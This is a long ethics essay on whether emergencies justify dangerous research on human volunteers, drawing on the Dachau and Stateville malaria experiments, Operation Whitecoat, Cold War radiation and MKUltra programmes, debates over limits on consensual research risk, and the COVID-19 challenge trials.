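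A signed form does not prove that consent was voluntary. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* lists inducements researchers have offered prisoners, including large payments, time away from the cell block and consideration for early parole. It also describes a 1968 study in which doctors, lawyers and other professionals were more reluctant than prisoners to join experiments with pathogens or toxins. The prisoners said taking part gave them a protected position and contact with doctors who cared about them. These inducements do not prove that the consent was invalid, since people outside prison also accept dangerous work for money. But if a prisoner agrees to be infected with malaria to get away from his cell block, his willingness is weak evidence that the risk is reasonable.

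German researchers also studied malaria during the war. *The victims of unethical human experiments and coerced research under National Socialism* reports 1,091 confirmed victims of the malaria experiments at the Dachau concentration camp between 1942 and 1945. These prisoners could not refuse. Claus Schilling, who ran the experiments, asked at his trial to continue the research on volunteers. Stateville was better than Dachau because its researchers came closer to following the ordinary rules, above all the rule about consent. Urgent military need cannot explain the difference, since both governments could claim it.

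Military need did not guarantee useful science either. According to *History of Human Challenge Studies*, German and Japanese wartime researchers claimed to be protecting soldiers from infectious diseases, but much of their work had no sound scientific rationale and could not have helped develop that protection. If this is right, even someone willing to sacrifice people for a greater benefit could find none in the suffering of many of the victims.

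### Operation Whitecoat

The best evidence for research under threat comes from Operation Whitecoat, a US Army programme that ran from 1954 to 1973 at Fort Detrick in Maryland. American officials feared biological weapons but did not know how many germs it took to make a person ill, or whether an enemy could spread them through the air. About 2,300 men took part, most of them Seventh-day Adventists who refused to fight but were willing to serve as medics. The Los Angeles Times' *Taking a Germ Bullet* (2001) describes a 1955 test in which about 30 volunteers spent several nights in the Utah desert, waiting for a siren that signalled them to face into the wind and breathe. When the wind was right, the Army released the bacteria that cause Q fever. One 18-year-old fell ill two weeks later with fever, headache and blurred vision.

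The Army asked the men for consent before they joined the programme and twice more before each experiment. Researchers chose diseases they could treat, such as Q fever and tularemia, and gave antibiotics to the men exposed to these bacteria. The Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015) reports no deaths or long-term injuries in about 150 studies. The studies contributed to experimental vaccines and to safety equipment for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

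The claim about long-term injuries is less certain than it sounds. *An Assessment of Health Status among Medical Research Volunteers* (Pittman, Norris and colleagues, 2005), a survey by Army researchers, compared 358 former volunteers who had received vaccines, germs or other agents with 164 who had served as unexposed controls. The groups were equally healthy overall. Asthma was more common among men who had received a tularemia vaccine, at 13.3% against 2.4% of the controls, but the numbers were too small to show whether the vaccine was responsible. The researchers relied on what the men reported, and they recruited from the programme's alumni group, so they could have missed people who had died or lost touch. The results make widespread serious harm unlikely but cannot rule out rarer injuries.

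The men's consent is also open to doubt. The Los Angeles Times reports that the Army expected each man to volunteer for at least one experiment, though a few took part in none. Many would otherwise have gone to Korea or Vietnam. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan saw an element of coercion in any such offer from an officer to a soldier. But the newspaper found that many volunteers were grateful for the chance to join, and one said he knew nobody who felt deceived. A young man who prefers a week of Q fever to a year in Vietnam may be choosing sensibly, even if the government has limited his choices.

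Whitecoat supports the view that a serious threat can justify exposing willing people to considerable discomfort and some danger. It gives little support to suspending the rules, because the Army kept to most of them and deliberately avoided life-threatening infections. To estimate the lethal dose of smallpox or plague, its scientists infected both animals and volunteers with milder diseases, compared how many germs each needed to fall ill, and then tested the lethal germs on animals alone. In this case, urgency led to a safer design. But the knowledge could be used for attack as well as defence. Until 1969 Fort Detrick was also developing biological weapons, so the volunteers may have helped increase the danger they wanted to reduce.

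### Radiation and mind control

Other Cold War programmes dispensed with consent. In 1994 President Clinton asked an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate the US government's experiments between 1944 and 1974. The committee identified nearly 4,000, most of which used small amounts of radioactive material that probably did no physical harm. Some were much worse. Between 1945 and 1947, researchers injected plutonium into 18 hospital patients to learn how quickly the body excretes it. The government wanted this information to protect workers making atomic bombs, but the patients generally did not know what was in the injections.

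The government also released radioactive material into the open air. In the Green Run of December 1949, the Hanford plant in Washington State deliberately discharged radioactive iodine. The physicians' organisation IPPNW describes 12 further releases in Utah, New Mexico and Tennessee, which the public did not learn about until a government report in December 1993. People living downwind could not refuse or take precautions.

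Secrecy began as protection against a foreign enemy but soon served other purposes. In 1947 an official of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme, ordered staff to keep secret any document about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to lawsuits. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes the committee's 1995 report, which concluded that the radiation had probably done less harm than the initial secrecy and the later failures to deal honestly with the public. Because of the secrecy, patients and citizens could not object to the experiments, and outside scientists could not question whether the country's safety depended on them.

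The CIA's mind-control programme, MKUltra, had a similar origin. It began in 1953, when American officials feared that communist governments had learned to control people's minds. The agency gave LSD and other drugs to people who had not agreed to take them. One was Frank Olson, an Army scientist from Fort Detrick, who fell to his death from a New York hotel window nine days after colleagues secretly drugged him. In 1973 the agency's director had most of the files destroyed, so nobody can say how many people the programme harmed. It is not known to have produced a reliable method of mind control.

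These programmes show that officials who sincerely fear an enemy can go on breaking rules for years, including rules that have little to do with the danger. Asking the 18 patients for consent, for example, would have taken a few minutes. The programmes are not direct evidence against research on informed volunteers, because most of their subjects were neither informed nor volunteers.

### Speed and scientific standards

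Research exceptionalism is the view that a crisis permits departures from the usual scientific or ethical standards. London and Kimmelman (2020), in *Against pandemic research exceptionalism*, attack the scientific part of this view. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, hundreds of hasty clinical trials had begun, many of them duplicating one another or using designs unlikely to give unbiased results. London and Kimmelman argue that urgency makes good research more important, because doctors and health authorities will act on its results. They set out five conditions, which Technology Networks' *Is Research Quality Being Compromised During the COVID-19 Pandemic?* lists:

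1. Importance: the study addresses a significant gap in the evidence.
2. Rigorous design: it can separate the effect of a treatment from chance and bias.
3. Analytical integrity: researchers fix their methods in advance and keep to them.
4. Reporting: they publish complete results promptly, and in line with the planned analysis.
5. Feasibility: they can realistically recruit enough people and finish the study.

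The obvious reply is that delay also causes deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disease kills 1,000 people a day, that a drug would save 100 of them if it works, and that a careful trial takes 30 days longer than a quick one. Waiting for the careful trial then means 3,000 more deaths if the drug works, or 300 in expectation if only one drug in ten does. The quick trial never misses a drug that works, but it wrongly approves a third of those that do not, and each of these kills 20 people a day for 100 days before doctors notice. These mistakes cause 600 expected deaths, so the careful trial is better. If one drug in four works, waiting causes 750 expected deaths and the mistakes cause 500, so the quick trial is better.

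London and Kimmelman are therefore not right in every possible case. But researchers often don't have to choose between speed and rigour. *Crises are no excuse for lowering standards of clinical research* (McGill University, 2020) quotes their view that rigorous methods can be the most efficient way to find out what works. Britain's RECOVERY trial provided strong evidence for this. It began in March 2020, assigned hospital patients to treatments at random, and by mid-June had shown that the cheap steroid dexamethasone reduces deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. It also found no benefit from hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already prescribing.

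A near-lethal experiment on volunteers could satisfy all five conditions, so they do not settle how much risk is acceptable. They are more useful for testing whether the study would reduce the danger. Someone who says that an emergency leaves no time for a proper design is admitting that the result may be wrong, which lowers the expected benefit. Anyone who justifies the risk to volunteers by the value of the knowledge cannot consistently use the same emergency to excuse a design that may fail to produce it.

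### Distrusting one's own claim of necessity

Researchers who believe that only their experiment can prevent a disaster may be sincere, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, explains in the 2008 essay "Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)" why sincerity is not enough. Humans evolved in groups where power brought advantages, and people who broke the rules "for the good of the tribe" often benefited themselves. They did not have to be lying, since evolution could favour an honest feeling of justification. That feeling is therefore poor evidence that breaking the rule is right.

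Yudkowsky does not deny that consequences are what matter. He claims that, because of this bias, people who judge each case by its apparent consequences will produce worse results than people who keep certain rules. Philosophers sometimes stipulate that killing one innocent person will certainly save five. Yudkowsky answers that no human can know this, though an artificial mind without the bias might be able to.

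Suppose that people who feel sure they must break a rule are right once in 20 times. When they are right they save 1,000 lives, and when they are wrong they lose 100. On average, each violation saves 50 lives and loses 95, so it is better to keep the rule. But if being right would save a million lives, each violation saves 50,000 on average and still loses only 95. Existential stakes seem to outweigh the reason for distrust, as they outweigh most things in an expected-value calculation. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that the million lives are part of the biased person's estimate, and that a mistaken violation might itself be catastrophic. Both points are sound, but neither guarantees that keeping the rule is better.

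The historical record gives some independent support for the distrust. Solbakk and colleagues cite a British Medical Association report that lists risk factors for abusive research, including the perception of an urgent and overriding scientific need or of a national necessity. An honest researcher with a good case for an emergency will show both signs, so they don't prove abuse, but they are a reason to have someone else check the case.

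Independent review should be the last rule that an emergency suspends, because it protects against mistakes about the emergency itself. Committees can meet at night, consult outside experts by telephone and give a decision in days. A team with only an hour to act could not wait for them, but research rarely begins so suddenly. Even the COVID-19 challenge trials, proposed in March 2020 to save time, did not infect anyone until a year later.

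## How much risk consent can make permissible

Premise 5 of the argument from catastrophe holds that valid consent and a sufficient benefit make any risk permissible. The written rules do not clearly contradict this, since they set no maximum risk for consenting adults. But Segal and Wendler (2024), in *The Normative Power of Consent and Limits on Research Risks*, point out that most review committees and commentators think some risks are too high anyway. If this view is right, premise 5 is false.

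Premise 5 requires both consent and benefit, which makes it stricter than two simpler views. A libertarian might hold that consent alone justifies any risk, and a consequentialist might hold that a large enough benefit does. *Exploring the ethics of tuberculosis human challenge models* describes both views and adds that neither has widespread support.

### The case against an upper limit

Shaw (2014) argues on libertarian grounds, in *The right to participate in high-risk research*, that committees should never reject a study as too dangerous. Adults are entitled to decide what happens to their own bodies, and a committee that rejects a study because of its risks makes that decision for them. On this view, committees should only make sure that volunteers receive a full explanation of the risks and possible benefits.

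Most people would find Shaw's view too permissive. Steuwer gives the example of exposing willing volunteers to a very high risk of death to find a cure for a minor cosmetic condition that affects a few people worldwide. On Shaw's view, the committee could only check that the volunteers had the facts. A defender of the argument from catastrophe doesn't need such a strong claim, since premise 5 allows a committee to reject the cosmetic study because its benefit is too small.

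A right over one's own body also protects mainly against interference, whereas a research volunteer needs other people's help. Różyńska has objected that Shaw's proposed right overlooks research's social mission and collaborative nature. A surgeon who refuses to amputate a healthy leg on request does not violate the patient's rights, and the same seems true of a researcher who declines to run a near-lethal study on a volunteer.

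Quigley (2024), in *Why Restrict Medical Effective Altruism?*, concedes that refusing to cooperate with a choice is not strictly the same as blocking it. But Quigley argues that medical professionals have a reason to promote public health, which the study would by assumption do. If they refuse only to protect the volunteer from the volunteer's own generosity, they are still being paternalistic. This argument works well against a committee that stops a willing researcher, but it is less convincing against a researcher who is not prepared to do the study on the volunteer.

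*'Risky Research' Redux* (Chappell 2021) relies on benefit as well as consent. It argues that two values should guide public policy: beneficence, which means doing good overall, and autonomy, which means letting people make their own decisions about their lives. Valuable research on willing volunteers serves both, so on this view there is no good reason to forbid it. The social value of the information only has to outweigh the risk.

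The second step is true almost by definition. The first is more doubtful because it leaves out any value besides autonomy and beneficence that might count against the study, such as a duty not to gravely harm even someone who consents. Chappell challenges opponents to name a value that could outweigh those two combined, and most arguments for a limit on consensual risk try to do so.

Chappell and the philosopher Peter Singer have also proposed a principle of risk parity. Under this principle, if society may expose health workers or poor people to a certain level of risk to reduce the overall harm from a virus, it may also expose fully informed volunteers to a comparable risk in promising research on the virus. This is harder to reject, but it is much weaker than premise 5. Because it covers only comparable risks, it does not support a study far more dangerous than anything society asks of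 nurses.

The philosopher Nir Eyal argued in 2020 that emergencies rule out a fixed limit. Quigley's summary of the argument comes to this:

1. No moral rule holds whatever the consequences.
2. A fixed upper limit on research risk would be such a rule.
3. In some conceivable emergency, a study that exceeded the limit would be extraordinarily valuable.

It follows that the limit would need an exception in at least one conceivable case. This is hard to dispute, but a 1% limit with an exception for catastrophes would meet that requirement. Consent also plays no part in the argument. If no rule is absolute, neither is the rule that participants must agree, so a defender who relies on Eyal's reasoning will find it harder to insist on volunteers.

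### A number and the reasons for it

In 2012, the bioethicist David Resnik proposed limiting a healthy volunteer's chance of death, permanent disability or serious illness to 1%. Researchers could go slightly above 1% if the study addressed a compelling public health or social problem and outside experts assessed the risk. Resnik accepts that the limit is paternalistic, but argues that volunteers usually do not fully understand the risks.

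The exception is far too narrow to support the argument from catastrophe. It might cover a risk of 1.2%, but not one of 10%, even in a study that would prevent human extinction. It also would not have covered Walter Reed's yellow fever experiments, in which volunteers had much more than a 1% chance of severe illness.

A single percentage is also a crude measure of harm, because a 0.9% chance of death passes while a 3% chance of a severe illness from which everyone recovers does not. Other proposals consider the kind of harm. One listed in *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies* would rule out infections that are irreversible, incurable or possibly fatal. But almost any infection can occasionally kill, so someone would still have to decide how small a risk of death to ignore.

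Researchers could also get around a percentage limit on risk by holding a lottery. Suppose a study needs to expose 100 people to a 50% risk of death, and the researchers choose them at random from 5,000 volunteers. On joining, each volunteer has a 2% chance of selection and therefore a 1% chance of death, so the study meets a 1% limit even though about 50 people will die. Steuwer responds by measuring the risk when the researchers act, which is after the draw, when each of the 100 faces a 50% risk. This closes the loophole by limiting what researchers may do, but a volunteer might still reasonably accept a 1% risk on joining.

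Many supporters of a limit argue that if volunteers die, people may stop trusting doctors and researchers. Eyal rejects absolute limits but takes this concern seriously. Eyal's *Utilitarianism and Research Ethics* describes a woman who wants to join an important study in which she will probably suffer a serious injury. A utilitarian might exclude her because her injury could damage the trust on which vaccination and organ donation depend.

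Segal and Wendler object that the danger to trust depends on whether the public finds out and how it reacts. The same risk might then be acceptable in a secret study, or while the public is distracted by a war or pandemic. Limiting risk to preserve trust would therefore protect volunteers least in the emergencies when researchers are most likely to propose dangerous studies. Quigley adds that a faster vaccine might even increase trust. The possible loss of trust should count against a study when calculating its expected value, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

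*A few remarks on limits of research risks and research payments* (Różyńska, 2022) also appeals to trust, but its better argument is about power. Researchers know more than volunteers about the study and its risks, and they control how it is designed and run, which affects how dangerous it is. They and their sponsors are also usually in a stronger social and economic position. Różyńska argues that consent therefore does not reliably protect volunteers from risks they would not want.

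Some of these inequalities are easier to remedy than others. An independent expert could explain the risks, and researchers could recruit only people who are financially secure. Control is harder to share because a volunteer with an experimental infection or implant depends on the research team for monitoring and rescue. Still, the argument would not justify a limit for every volunteer, since a wealthy virologist who helped design the study has little need of this protection.

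Różyńska leaves the exact limit to a procedure. The committee first checks that the risks are necessary, as small as possible and proportionate to the benefits. It then checks, usually with a lawyer's help, whether a person can legally consent to that much risk. Finally, it asks representatives of the affected groups, including likely participants and likely beneficiaries, whether the risk is reasonable and not too high in itself. In a study meant to prevent extinction, everyone alive is a likely beneficiary, and nearly all of them would benefit without taking the risk. Their approval would be weak evidence that the risk was acceptable, so the views of likely participants would have to count for more.

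### Consent as a power

Segal and Wendler try to derive the limit on risk from consent itself. Their main example is a study that enrols ten competent adults, exposes each to a 50% risk of death and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a slightly better treatment for a common illness. On average, five volunteers would die. The expected benefit would equal that loss if success were worth 50,000 lives, which is possible if enough people have the illness. Segal and Wendler think the study would still be unethical, mainly because the risk to the volunteers is excessive.

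Segal and Wendler describe consent as a normative power, which is an ability to change what people are morally permitted or required to do. If you promise to collect a friend from the airport, you give yourself a duty. If you invite the friend into your home, you waive your right that they stay out, which makes it permissible for them to enter. But you cannot make it permissible for your friend to enslave you, or to play Russian roulette with a gun to your head. Segal and Wendler's explanation is that consent lacks the power to permit these acts, not that your consent succeeds and the act is wrong for some other reason, such as its effect on public order.

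Philosophers disagree about why people have the power to make actions permissible by consenting to them, so Segal and Wendler offer two principles. The Interest Principle applies if we have this power because it is good for us. Consent then cannot make an action permissible if people are better off without the power to permit it. Even people with full decision-making capacity make mistakes, and a power to consent to slavery would expose them to terrible ones while almost never helping them. Segal and Wendler think the same is true of a power to let others impose a 50% risk of death for the benefit of third parties.

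Segal and Wendler's principle depends on whether people are better off with a general power to accept a given level of risk. If they are, a person's consent to that risk still counts when giving it is bad for that person. A rule that required each act of consent to be good for the person who gives it would forbid even small sacrifices for others. It would also invalidate ordinary bad choices, such as buying something overpriced, and so give people with poor judgement less power over their own lives than people with good judgement.

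If our power to make harms permissible by consenting comes from our autonomy, the Respect Principle applies. Under this principle, consent cannot make a harm permissible if treating someone as able to consent to it would be disrespectful. Segal and Wendler argue that respecting people includes taking their other interests seriously, such as their interest in staying alive, as well as letting them make decisions. Torturing someone is disrespectful even if they agreed to it. What respect requires also depends on context. Some climbers and skydivers find a meaning in danger that nothing safer could give them, and stopping them might be disrespectful, but research volunteers usually have safer ways of helping others.

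Segal and Wendler apply both principles to kidney biopsies, in which researchers take samples of kidney tissue to study disease. They put the risk of death at 1.25 to 30 per 10,000 biopsies, compared with 3 to 6 per 10,000 kidney donations. People have a strong interest in being able to give someone a kidney, and it would be insulting to treat them as incapable of consenting to it. Segal and Wendler conclude that people can also consent to a research biopsy.

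The comparison is loose, because the highest estimate for biopsy is five times the highest for donation. Segal and Wendler note that the biopsy figures come from patients with kidney disease, so healthy people may face a lower risk. A more serious problem is the gap between the 0.3% risk that their two principles permit and the 50% risk that they forbid, which is more than 160 times as high. Resnik's 1% falls in this gap, as do many of the risks that a committee might find difficult. Segal and Wendler accept that theory cannot supply exact numbers and leave them to the judgement of reasonable, informed people.

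### When the benefit is human survival

The study with a 50% risk is a poor test of premise 5. It offers a tiny chance of a modest improvement, so someone might reject it simply as a case of fanaticism. A better test is a study that has the same risk but would help to prevent extinction.

Segal and Wendler argue that whether a person can consent depends only on the net risk. If so, the study's purpose is irrelevant, and a 50% risk is too high even to save humanity. Their reason is that our interest in avoiding a danger depends on how great it is. That is true, but that interest must be weighed against our interest in being *able* to accept the danger, which depends on what we could achieve by accepting it. Segal and Wendler themselves mention firefighting and donating organs to people we love. They also leave room for the view that a terminally ill person can consent to being killed while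 a healthy person cannot. It is hard to see why purpose and circumstances would matter in these cases but not in research.

Once the study's purpose counts, the Interest Principle can support dangerous research. In the earlier invented example, 100 volunteers each face a 50% risk of death, and the study lowers the probability of extinction by one in ten million. A person chosen at random from 8 billion has a 1 in 80 million chance of being a volunteer, and therefore a 1 in 160 million chance of dying in the study. The study lowers the same person's chance of dying in the catastrophe by 1 in 10 million, which is 16 times the risk it adds. People in general are therefore better off if volunteers have the power to consent. Even if the study were certain to kill all 100 volunteers, the reduction in risk would still be eight times the added risk.

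The result changes if people make mistakes. Suppose they also join useless studies of the same size and danger because someone has persuaded them that humanity is at stake. With more than 15 useless studies for every useful one, the power to consent causes more deaths than it prevents. If the studies are certain to kill, the threshold falls to seven. Nobody knows the true ratio, but 15 to one does not seem especially pessimistic, because there is little experience that could correct a mistaken claim about preventing extinction. People who are easily persuaded would also be in more danger than everyone else. The Interest Principle can therefore permit near-lethal research only where the evidence for its value is unusually reliable.

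In the most extreme emergency, volunteers might not be making a sacrifice. Imagine that a virus will kill everyone within a year unless ten people undergo a procedure. The procedure kills half of those who undergo it and, independently, has an 80% chance of producing a cure. If all ten refuse, they will die. If all ten agree, each has a 40% chance of survival (0.5 × 0.8). A doctor could recommend the procedure to them for their own good, without relying on premise 5. But this holds only if each of the ten is indispensable. If a substitute would take the place of anyone who refuses, the person refusing has an 80% chance of survival, so agreeing is a sacrifice.

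The Respect Principle is harder to test with arithmetic because it concerns how one person treats another. Segal and Wendler's point that research volunteers have safer ways to help others would not apply if this study were the only way to prevent extinction. A volunteer might also have devoted their life to preventing extinction, as a climber devotes theirs to mountains. Segal and Wendler reply that a few unusual volunteers are no reason to abandon a rule that protects many others from disrespect. That is a good argument for keeping the rule, but a committee could keep it and still make an exception for one volunteer after examining that person very carefully.

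Suppose, though, that consent cannot make a 50% risk permissible. A defender could still say, with Eyal, that preventing extinction is important enough to override the wrong done to the volunteers. But this would abandon premise 5, since the stakes would then provide the justification and the volunteers would still have a complaint. It would also be harder to explain why the stakes do not justify using people who have refused. The best answer is probably that consent can weaken a complaint without removing it, so wronging a volunteer takes less justification than wronging someone who refused. That seems plausible, but it concedes that the volunteers are wronged, which is much less comfortable than claiming that they have given researchers permission.

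### Stopping, asking and equipping a hero

Steuwer thinks that people can waive their right not to be put at risk, much as they can waive their right to bodily integrity. He nevertheless limits what researchers may do with such a waiver. A study's risks are acceptable if they meet any one of three standards:

1. Favourable prospect: taking part is in the volunteer's own interest. The researcher acts like a doctor who recommends a promising treatment.
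2. Justifiable risk: the risk is low enough, given the benefit to others, that it would be permissible even without consent. An ambulance imposes a risk of this kind on pedestrians. Researchers need consent only because they also intrude on the volunteer's body and privacy.
3. Moderate sacrifice: only consent makes the risk permissible, and the sacrifice is neither excessive nor pointless. Steuwer's model is the volunteers who joined rural ambulance crews during the COVID-19 pandemic and spent long periods close to patients who might be infected.

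Under the last of these standards, consent makes more risk permissible, but not extreme self-sacrifice. Some opponents of limits compare research with climbing El Capitan, a huge cliff in California, without ropes. They argue that forbidding a dangerous study would be paternalistic, just as forbidding the climb would be. Steuwer argues that the cases differ because researchers ask people to take the risk, so they must be able to justify the request. Researchers also create the risk for their own purposes, whereas the climber needs nobody's help.

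His example of the rescuer at the burning skyscraper is meant to show that it may be wrong to stop a hero and also wrong to equip one. But if the rescuer is going in anyway, a fireproof suit makes them safer, and it would be cruel to withhold it. Handing over the key to a locked door is different, because it makes a probably fatal attempt possible. A near-lethal experiment is like the key, because without the researchers the volunteer would be in no danger.

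Even so, it isn't clear that one should always withhold the key. Suppose the rescuer is certain to die and certain to save 2,000 people, there is no other way to put out the fire, and the rescuer calmly asks for the key. Many people would hand it over, perhaps with horror. Steuwer would presumably call the sacrifice excessive, since the rescuer's small chance of survival already troubles him in the original case. Yet he tentatively accepts that a great loss of life can override the need to justify an action to each person it affects. He raises this when discussing why a study that wrongs nobody might still be wrong, but a defender of the argument from catastrophe could use the same idea to justify giving the rescuer the key.

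### The scientist and the soldier

A scientist who experiments on herself avoids several of these objections. She knows as much about the danger as anyone, nobody has talked her into it, and no research team has power over her. Her case resembles the tentative exception in *The Nuremberg Code*. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* to test his theory that it causes stomach disease. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the bacterium.

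The case supports premise 5 less than it might seem to. Forbidding Marshall to drink from a flask in his own laboratory would have been like forbidding the climb. But a scientist cannot open her own skull to insert an implant, and the surgeon who does it for her has to justify the operation. She may also be a poor judge of the benefit, because her own theory is at stake. Her willingness to go first proves that she is sincere, but not that the theory is right, and it may pressure junior colleagues to follow her.

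The example of soldiers makes a limit on risk harder to defend. The philosopher Alex London proposed that society should judge research risks by comparing them with those of similar activities it already accepts, such as volunteer firefighting and paramedic work. Quigley, who had volunteered for a COVID-19 challenge trial, accepts this test but thinks London's examples are too cautious. People may join an army in wartime despite an obvious danger of death, and society honours them for it. "If soldiers can be heroes, why can't research volunteers?" Quigley asks, and concludes that the test sets essentially no maximum risk, provided the volunteers choose freely and the expected benefits outweigh the harms.

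Quigley argues that some differences between soldiering and research count in research's favor. Soldiers are paid, and bioethicists worry that payment can distort a person's choice. If the risk is acceptable even with that worry, it should be more acceptable for an unpaid volunteer. Society also lets people risk their lives for the thrill of it, so it would be odd to forbid them from taking the same risk for the sake of others.

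Paquette and Shah (2020), in *Towards Identifying an Upper Limit of Risk*, defend an upper limit and think that comparing research with other dangerous activities is the most promising way to find it. But they point out that those activities bring more certain benefits than research does, and considerable social esteem. Society could easily give volunteers more esteem, but it could not make the benefits certain. Few research volunteers will ever know what their risk achieved as clearly as a firefighter who carries a child out of a house. Quigley would answer that uncertainty has already reduced the expected benefit, so it should not count against the study again.

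Steuwer's distinction between allowing and equipping does not separate the two cases either, because armies recruit soldiers, arm them and send them into danger for purposes the soldiers did not choose. Jonas's contrast between acting and being acted upon also fails to separate them, because a person who knowingly accepts a dangerous infection to protect others seems to be acting too.

A better reply is that most soldiers do not agree to near-certain death. A recruit accepts an unknown chance of later facing a very dangerous mission, whereas a volunteer in a near-lethal study accepts the whole danger at once, so enlistment is a poor precedent for such a study. A closer comparison is a soldier who volunteers for a mission that almost nobody will survive. Many people think that a commander may accept the offer if the war is just, the mission is vital and nothing safer would work. These conditions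 closely resemble premises 1 to 3, and this judgment is probably the best evidence that consent can sometimes make an extreme risk permissible. But the military practice of accepting such offers may itself be mistaken. Segal and Wendler make the general point that comparisons can show that we treat research volunteers no worse than other people, but not that we treat those other people well.

### Where the two sides still disagree

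The two sides disagree less in practice than in theory. Someone who rejects an absolute limit on risk can still want committees to follow a strict rule, because committees make mistakes and scandals do harm. Someone who supports a limit can accept, as Resnik does, that it has exceptions. Both could tell a committee to presume that a risk well above that of kidney donation is too high, and to demand extraordinary evidence before approving it.

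Segal and Wendler's study with a 50% risk would pass Chappell's test of proportion if enough patients stood to gain, but Segal and Wendler would reject it however many stood to gain. Różyńska's 2021 paper on the primacy of the human being leaves open what makes a risk unacceptable when it is already proportionate and as small as possible. Opponents of a limit say that nothing does. Supporters have suggested several answers, but none that a committee could use to decide whether to approve a 5% risk of death.

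The two sides also disagree about what researchers owe to volunteers who die. Suppose a near-lethal study saves humanity but kills half of its volunteers. In Chappell's view, nobody wronged the dead volunteers if they gave informed consent and the benefit was proportionate. Segal and Wendler hold that the researchers did wrong them, because the volunteers' consent never gave the researchers permission, even if the world was right to be grateful.

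## The COVID-19 challenge trials as a test

The COVID-19 pandemic allows a partial test of the argument from catastrophe. In 2020 some researchers wanted to infect healthy volunteers so that a vaccine would arrive sooner, while others warned that this would be too dangerous or too slow. A trial eventually took place, so we can compare both sides' expectations with the results. The test is only partial because COVID-19 did not threaten human survival and rarely killed young adults.

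### Why infect people on purpose

Before regulators approve a vaccine, researchers normally run a field trial. They give volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and compare how many in each group catch the disease in daily life. Most volunteers are never exposed to the germ during the trial, so the groups have to be very large. Moderna's COVID-19 field trial had 30,420 volunteers, according to the textbook chapter *Medical Challenge Trials*.

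A challenge trial can be smaller than a field trial because researchers deliberately expose every participant to the virus. Suppose they need 30 infections in the placebo group to judge whether a vaccine works. If 1% of unvaccinated people catch the virus during a field trial, the researchers need 3,000 people in each group. If deliberate exposure infects 60% of unvaccinated people, the researchers need only 50 in each group and have the result within weeks of exposure.

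*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* (Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith, 2020) proposed such a trial on 31 March. Researchers would first look for a dose of virus that infected most people without making them sicker than a natural infection does. They would then give about 100 volunteers a vaccine or a placebo, wait for immunity to develop, expose them all and measure the virus in their throats every day. If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people, including the elderly, would receive it in an ordinary study of its short-term safety.

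Eyal and colleagues thought preparations for a challenge trial might take several weeks, and the whole process might be several months shorter than a field trial. They cited a model in which COVID-19 killed 20 million people that year even if governments slowed its spread. They also thought challenge trials could protect people from harmful vaccines. Some experimental vaccines against related viruses had made animals sicker when they later caught the infection. Researchers could watch for this effect by exposing a few volunteers at a time, and stop before thousands of people had taken the vaccine.

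They gave six reasons for expecting the risk to volunteers to stay low:

1. All volunteers would be healthy and aged about 20 to 45.
2. The vaccine might protect some of those who received it.
3. Many volunteers would probably have caught the virus later anyway.
4. Researchers would recruit people who were especially likely to catch it.
5. Volunteers would have frequent checks and the best available care, even if hospitals were short of equipment.
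6. Doctors might have an effective drug by the time the trial began.

The two points about natural infection lower the net risk, because volunteers would have been in danger at home too, but they do not make the trial itself safer. Someone who was almost certain to catch COVID-19 might even be better off catching it under observation in a good hospital. Eyal and colleagues therefore thought the net risk might be negative. If it was, taking part would be in the volunteers' own interest, and nobody would need premise 5 to justify the trial.

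### How dangerous it seemed

The risk depended heavily on age. *Key criteria for the ethical acceptability of COVID-19 human challenge studies*, by Jamrozik, Littler and colleagues, reports that about 1% of infected people aged 18 to 30 needed hospital treatment and about 0.03% died. These estimates, which the World Health Organization (WHO) used in its guidance of May 2020, included people with other illnesses, so the risk for screened volunteers was probably lower. At these rates, infecting 100 people would lead to one hospital admission on average and a 3% chance of at least one death.

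A 0.03% risk of death is close to the lower estimates for donating a kidney. The risk of hospital admission is harder to judge, but if admission counts as a serious illness, a 1% chance of it is at the limit Resnik proposed for healthy volunteers.

Susan Bull and colleagues, in *SARS-CoV-2 challenge studies*, gave a similar range in September 2020 but doubted that researchers should seek out places with many infections. If a volunteer has a 60% chance of catching the virus anyway, and it is equally dangerous inside and outside the trial, the net risk of death falls from 3 in 10,000 to 1.2 in 10,000. This is a large relative reduction, but it is a difference of fewer than two deaths among 10,000 volunteers, and running the trial there would take doctors and equipment from a city that badly needed them.

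### Who should be allowed to take part

Willing people were easy to find. The campaign group 1Day Sooner formed in 2020 to press for challenge trials and to list people willing to join one. Discover describes it as part of effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use their time and money where they will do the most good. Solbakk and colleagues reported that more than 30,000 people had come forward for COVID-19 challenge studies by November. Signing up is not the same as consenting, however. A British team later telephoned people who had registered for its own trial, and 593 of the roughly 2,400 it reached had lost interest.

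The WHO guidance required every trial to meet eight conditions: a strong scientific justification, benefits that outweighed the risks, public consultation, coordination with regulators and health authorities, an experienced site, low-risk participants, review by a specialised independent committee, and rigorous consent. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics pointed out that the guidance neither endorsed nor rejected the trials.

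Some of these conditions are strict. Jamrozik and colleagues wanted "virtually no doubt" that volunteers understood the risks. They also wanted researchers to turn away people whose risk of infection was high because of an injustice, such as a nurse whose hospital provides no protective equipment. This conflicts with the advice to recruit people who are likely to catch the virus anyway, since their risk was often high because of crowded housing or unsafe jobs. The guidance was also based on the assumption that there are upper limits to acceptable research risk, so someone who accepts the guidance has no reason to accept premise 5.

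Savulescu and Wilkinson (2020), in *Extreme altruism in a pandemic*, went much further, proposing that competent nursing-home residents should be free to join risky challenge trials. They argued that if society lets people climb Everest for their own satisfaction, it should let them take at least equal risks for others. A resident who had already refused intensive care in a living will would not need a ventilator. They also suggested that soldiers might join risky research instead of serving in combat, and that dying patients might agree to lung biopsies that could hasten their deaths. They imagined that a nursing-home volunteer might be motivated by a wish to die, which raises a separate doubt about consent.

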